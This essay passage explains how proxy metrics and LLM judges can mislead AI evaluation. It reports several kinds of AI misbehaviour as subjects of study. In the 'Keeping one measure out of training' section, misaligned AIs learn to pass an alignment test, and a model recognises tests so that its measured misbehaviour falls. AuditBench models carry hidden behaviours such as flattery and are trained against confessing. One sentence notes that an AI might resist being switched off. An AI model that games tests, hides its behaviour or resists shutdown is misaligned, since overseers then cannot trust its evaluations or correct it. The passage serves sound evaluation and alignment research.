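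High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge will save any human labels. Suppose a chatbot gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 100. At best, the judge fails all 100 bad answers and also fails 100 good ones. Half of its "fail" verdicts are then false alarms, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is as informative as 1.8 labels without the judge. At worst, the judge passes everything. It still agrees with people on 90 per cent of the answers, but its verdicts give no information about which answers are bad.

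The proof assumes that scores are pass or fail, that people label a random sample, and that the judge is right at least half the time. It covers every method that gives an unbiased estimate without modelling how the scores depend on the question. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, but only for prediction-powered inference. In their experiments with pass or fail verdicts, a judge could more than halve the number of human labels needed only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The customer-service judge agrees with staff on 88 per cent of answers, far above the chatbot's pass rate, so the limit does not apply to it. Even so, with the simple correction, 200 human labels give an estimate only about as precise as 360 human labels would without the judge.

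Using a model as the judge, without any human labels, can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and 10 more, and model B gets the 80 right and 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right. It therefore gives A 90 points and B 85, although their true scores are 90 and 95. This matters most for new models, because they are likely to be better than the models available to judge them.

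There are ways around the limit. When answers are much easier to check than to produce, a judge can be right more often than the model. Evaluators can also ask a narrower question. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) considers a developer checking whether an update has made a model worse. Answers on which the old and new versions agree cannot affect the difference between them, so people need to label only the answers on which they disagree. If the versions disagree on 500 of 10,000 answers, comparing them on that set takes at most 500 labels. An automatic judge can suggest which answers to label first, and a bad judge wastes labels but does not invalidate the result.

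### Changing the proxy

These estimates hold only if nobody has trained the chatbot to satisfy the judge. Developers who do optimise a proxy can limit the damage in several ways.

One way to make decisions with an imperfect proxy is to replace the proxy as the situation changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the gain in the target per unit of resources spent on that feature. At each stage, their method optimises a proxy made up of the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity and holds the rest fixed. This moves resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most.

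In the recommendation website example, the squares of the four features can again sum to at most 100. If revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being start at 9, 3, 1 and 3, their total is 16. Revenue has the lowest sensitivity because it is already high, and diversity has the highest. Optimising the sum of these two while holding the others at 3 brings both to 6.4 and the total to 18.8. Engagement and well-being now have the highest sensitivity, so the next proxy includes one of them. Repeating this moves each feature towards 5 and the total towards its maximum of 20.

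Neth objects that this requires people to measure each feature when its turn comes and to know how much it contributes to the target. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. They also have to hold the other features fixed, which is difficult for features they cannot measure. He still thinks changing proxies can sometimes help. For example, he defends sceptics who "move the goalposts" when an AI system passes a test of intelligence, because if a system can pass without general intelligence, the test is faulty. A practical drawback of changing proxies is that nobody can compare the new scores directly with the old ones.

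### Using several proxies

Developers can also require a model to do well on several proxies. If three proxies each miss a given fault 20 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time. If they miss it for the same reason, the figure is still 20 per cent. Risk tools that all define reoffending as a new arrest share a source of error in this way.

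If people average the scores from several proxies, a model can make up for a poor score on one by exploiting a flaw in another. Requiring a minimum score on each proxy prevents this. But as Neth points out, no way of combining scores helps with a feature that none of the proxies measures.

### Stopping in time

Neth's third option, which he calls "chill optimization", is to maximise the best available proxy and stop when the target starts to fall. People then only need to know whether the target is rising or falling, not by how much. After stopping, they can look for a better proxy and start again.

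It can be hard to tell even whether optimizing a proxy is helping or harming the goal. Coaching raises this year's marks, but its effect on whether pupils read for pleasure may take years to appear. When outcomes do get worse, the cause may be something other than the coaching, such as a flu epidemic that kept pupils at home. There can also be legal or institutional reasons to continue optimizing the proxy, and Neth notes that an AI system might resist being switched off.

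Regular human checks can help if they cover enough answers. In the chatbot example, each estimate has a margin of error of 4.7 points, so the difference between two independent estimates has a margin of about 6.7. A company that checks 200 answers before a round of training and another 200 after it could easily miss a fall of 5 points.

### Keeping one measure out of training

Another precaution is to reserve one measure for testing and never train on it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates this with an invented test for whether an AI is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended. Suppose the developers have many ideas for training an AI, but only 10 per cent of them produce an aligned one. Aligned AIs pass the test 90 per cent of the time, and misaligned ones pass it 10 per cent of the time. A tiny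 change would be enough to make a misaligned AI pass.

If the developers reward an AI during training for passing the test, then according to the post, misaligned AIs will learn to pass without becoming aligned. The chance that a passing AI is aligned then stays near 10 per cent. The developers could instead test each AI only after training and discard those that fail. Out of 100 AIs, 9 of the 10 aligned ones would pass, and so would 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so half of the AIs that pass would be aligned. This takes between five and six training runs for each AI that passes.

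The post compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers to translate a sentence and pays the first who can. Bob uses the same test but advertises it on a poster, so people who don't speak French look up the translation before they reach him.

The figure of 50 per cent depends on favourable assumptions. If only 1 per cent of AIs are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing AI has only a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. A commenter adds that the training ideas probably succeed or fail together. If they all fail, every AI that passes is misaligned, however many the developers discard. Developers also use each test result to choose what to try next, so the test gradually becomes a training signal. The post argues that this is a much smaller problem than training on the test directly. ImageNet classifiers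 largely kept their ranking on a new test set after years of reuse of the old one, which offers some support for this view.

Another commenter objects that keeping a measure out of training is not always best. Suppose that training on the test raised the share of aligned AIs from 10 to 60 per cent, but also made every misaligned AI pass. An AI that passed would be more likely to be aligned than one that passed a test kept out of training, but the test could no longer identify misaligned AIs. That could be a good trade if developers had strong independent reasons to expect the 60 per cent, but they could not use the test to find out if they were wrong.

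A test can also lose its value without anyone training on it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by a team at Google DeepMind, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 0 per cent, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

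### Is a bad metric worse than none?

AI alignment researchers disagree about whether their field should adopt a metric. The dispute began with a proposal about alignment auditing, the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in AI systems. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) suggested that an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that help an AI agent find such behaviour in a standard set of test models. The metric would be the agent's success rate.

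Marks argues that researchers who design network architectures know what they are trying to do because they have perplexity to lower. Alignment researchers have no such number, so they can't easily tell which projects are working, and newcomers don't know what to work on. The field then follows a few prominent people, who disagree with each other and may be wrong. This is a strong argument because it shows that a field without a metric still relies on proxies, such as reputation and the reception of papers. With an explicit metric, outsiders can at least examine its faults.

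In the comments, Richard Ngo replied that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" because they lead people astray. In Neth's terms, he expects the actual proxy loss to be positive. His best argument is that major scientific advances change what scientists think is worth measuring. Nobody before Darwin could have specified which problems in biology the theory of evolution would solve, and a metric chosen in Galileo's time would have directed physicists away from most later discoveries. Ngo agrees that newcomers to alignment are confused, but thinks they should be, because the field is confusing. He thinks a metric would make them more confident without making them right, and wants them instead to develop their own judgement and test it by making new predictions.

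Marks agrees that bad metrics are worse than none, but denies that his is bad. He also points out that Ngo's argument would count against proposing any concrete problem, even one that involves no number. Solving a problem that nobody else can solve is good evidence of real insight, and he cites as an example the atomic physicists of 1945, whose bomb showed that their theories were sound.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how one proxy misled a Google DeepMind team and others revealed the problem. In 2024 the team worked on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler parts that people may be able to interpret. The team measured how accurately these parts reconstructed the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given improvement meant, and the team now thinks the metric slowed it down considerably. It learned more from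 practical tasks. For example, it found that classifiers built from these parts mostly did not work better on unfamiliar data. The team now asks whether success on any proxy task would convince it that it had made progress towards the goal.

Marks and others have since built a version of his metric. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. With a tool meant to make models more honest, the rate was 22.3 per cent, lower than with chat alone.

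Some tools produced useful evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them alone, but did not help the agent, which ignored or misread the evidence. Measuring the success rate therefore revealed a failure that a simpler proxy had missed, which supports Marks's proposal. But the results depended heavily on how the models had acquired their behaviours. The best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that learned from example conversations and then had the strongest training against confessing. Ryan Greenblatt had warned in the comments on Marks's proposal that the test models might differ too much from the dangerous systems that auditors care about. These results make his worry more serious, because a researcher could raise the score substantially by getting better at the easy models.

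The metric is useful for rejecting tools that don't help an agent even under favourable conditions. Using it to decide which research to fund would be risky, because that would discourage the kind of work Ngo wants to protect.

### What to report

Someone who has to act on a proxy result needs more than the number, so a useful report covers six things, illustrated here with the company that has the chatbot.

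| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Whether the chatbot's answers solve customers' problems |
| Proxy | The share of answers that staff would pass, estimated with an automatic judge |
| Assumed link | Staff can tell from the text alone whether an answer would solve the problem |
| Range tested | Questions in English from one month, answered by a chatbot not trained on the judge's verdicts |
| Uncertainty | 72 per cent, ± 4.7 points, based on 200 human labels |
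| Known failures | The judge passed 20 of the 60 answers that staff failed |

The uncertainty should cover every source of variation that affects the decision. The margin in the table applies to one version of the chatbot. A developer who uses FID to compare two methods of training image generators also has to include the variation between training runs with different seeds.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) is unusually open about its limits. Human experts scored only 15 of its 54 test cases for code quality, and a model calibrated on those experts' scores labelled the other 39, so the agreement figures mostly show how well a judge agrees with another model. All the judges and agents come from one family of models, and the faults the paper reports may be specific to that family. It reports a single run of each measurement and gives no confidence level for any result. A reader who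 wants to use a different judge can therefore see that the figures may not apply to it.

The assumed link between the proxy and the goal is the easiest item to leave out. If a report on the hospital software had stated the assumption that patients with equal needs cost the same to treat, a doctor whose poorer patients struggled to get appointments could have objected before any hospital used the software.
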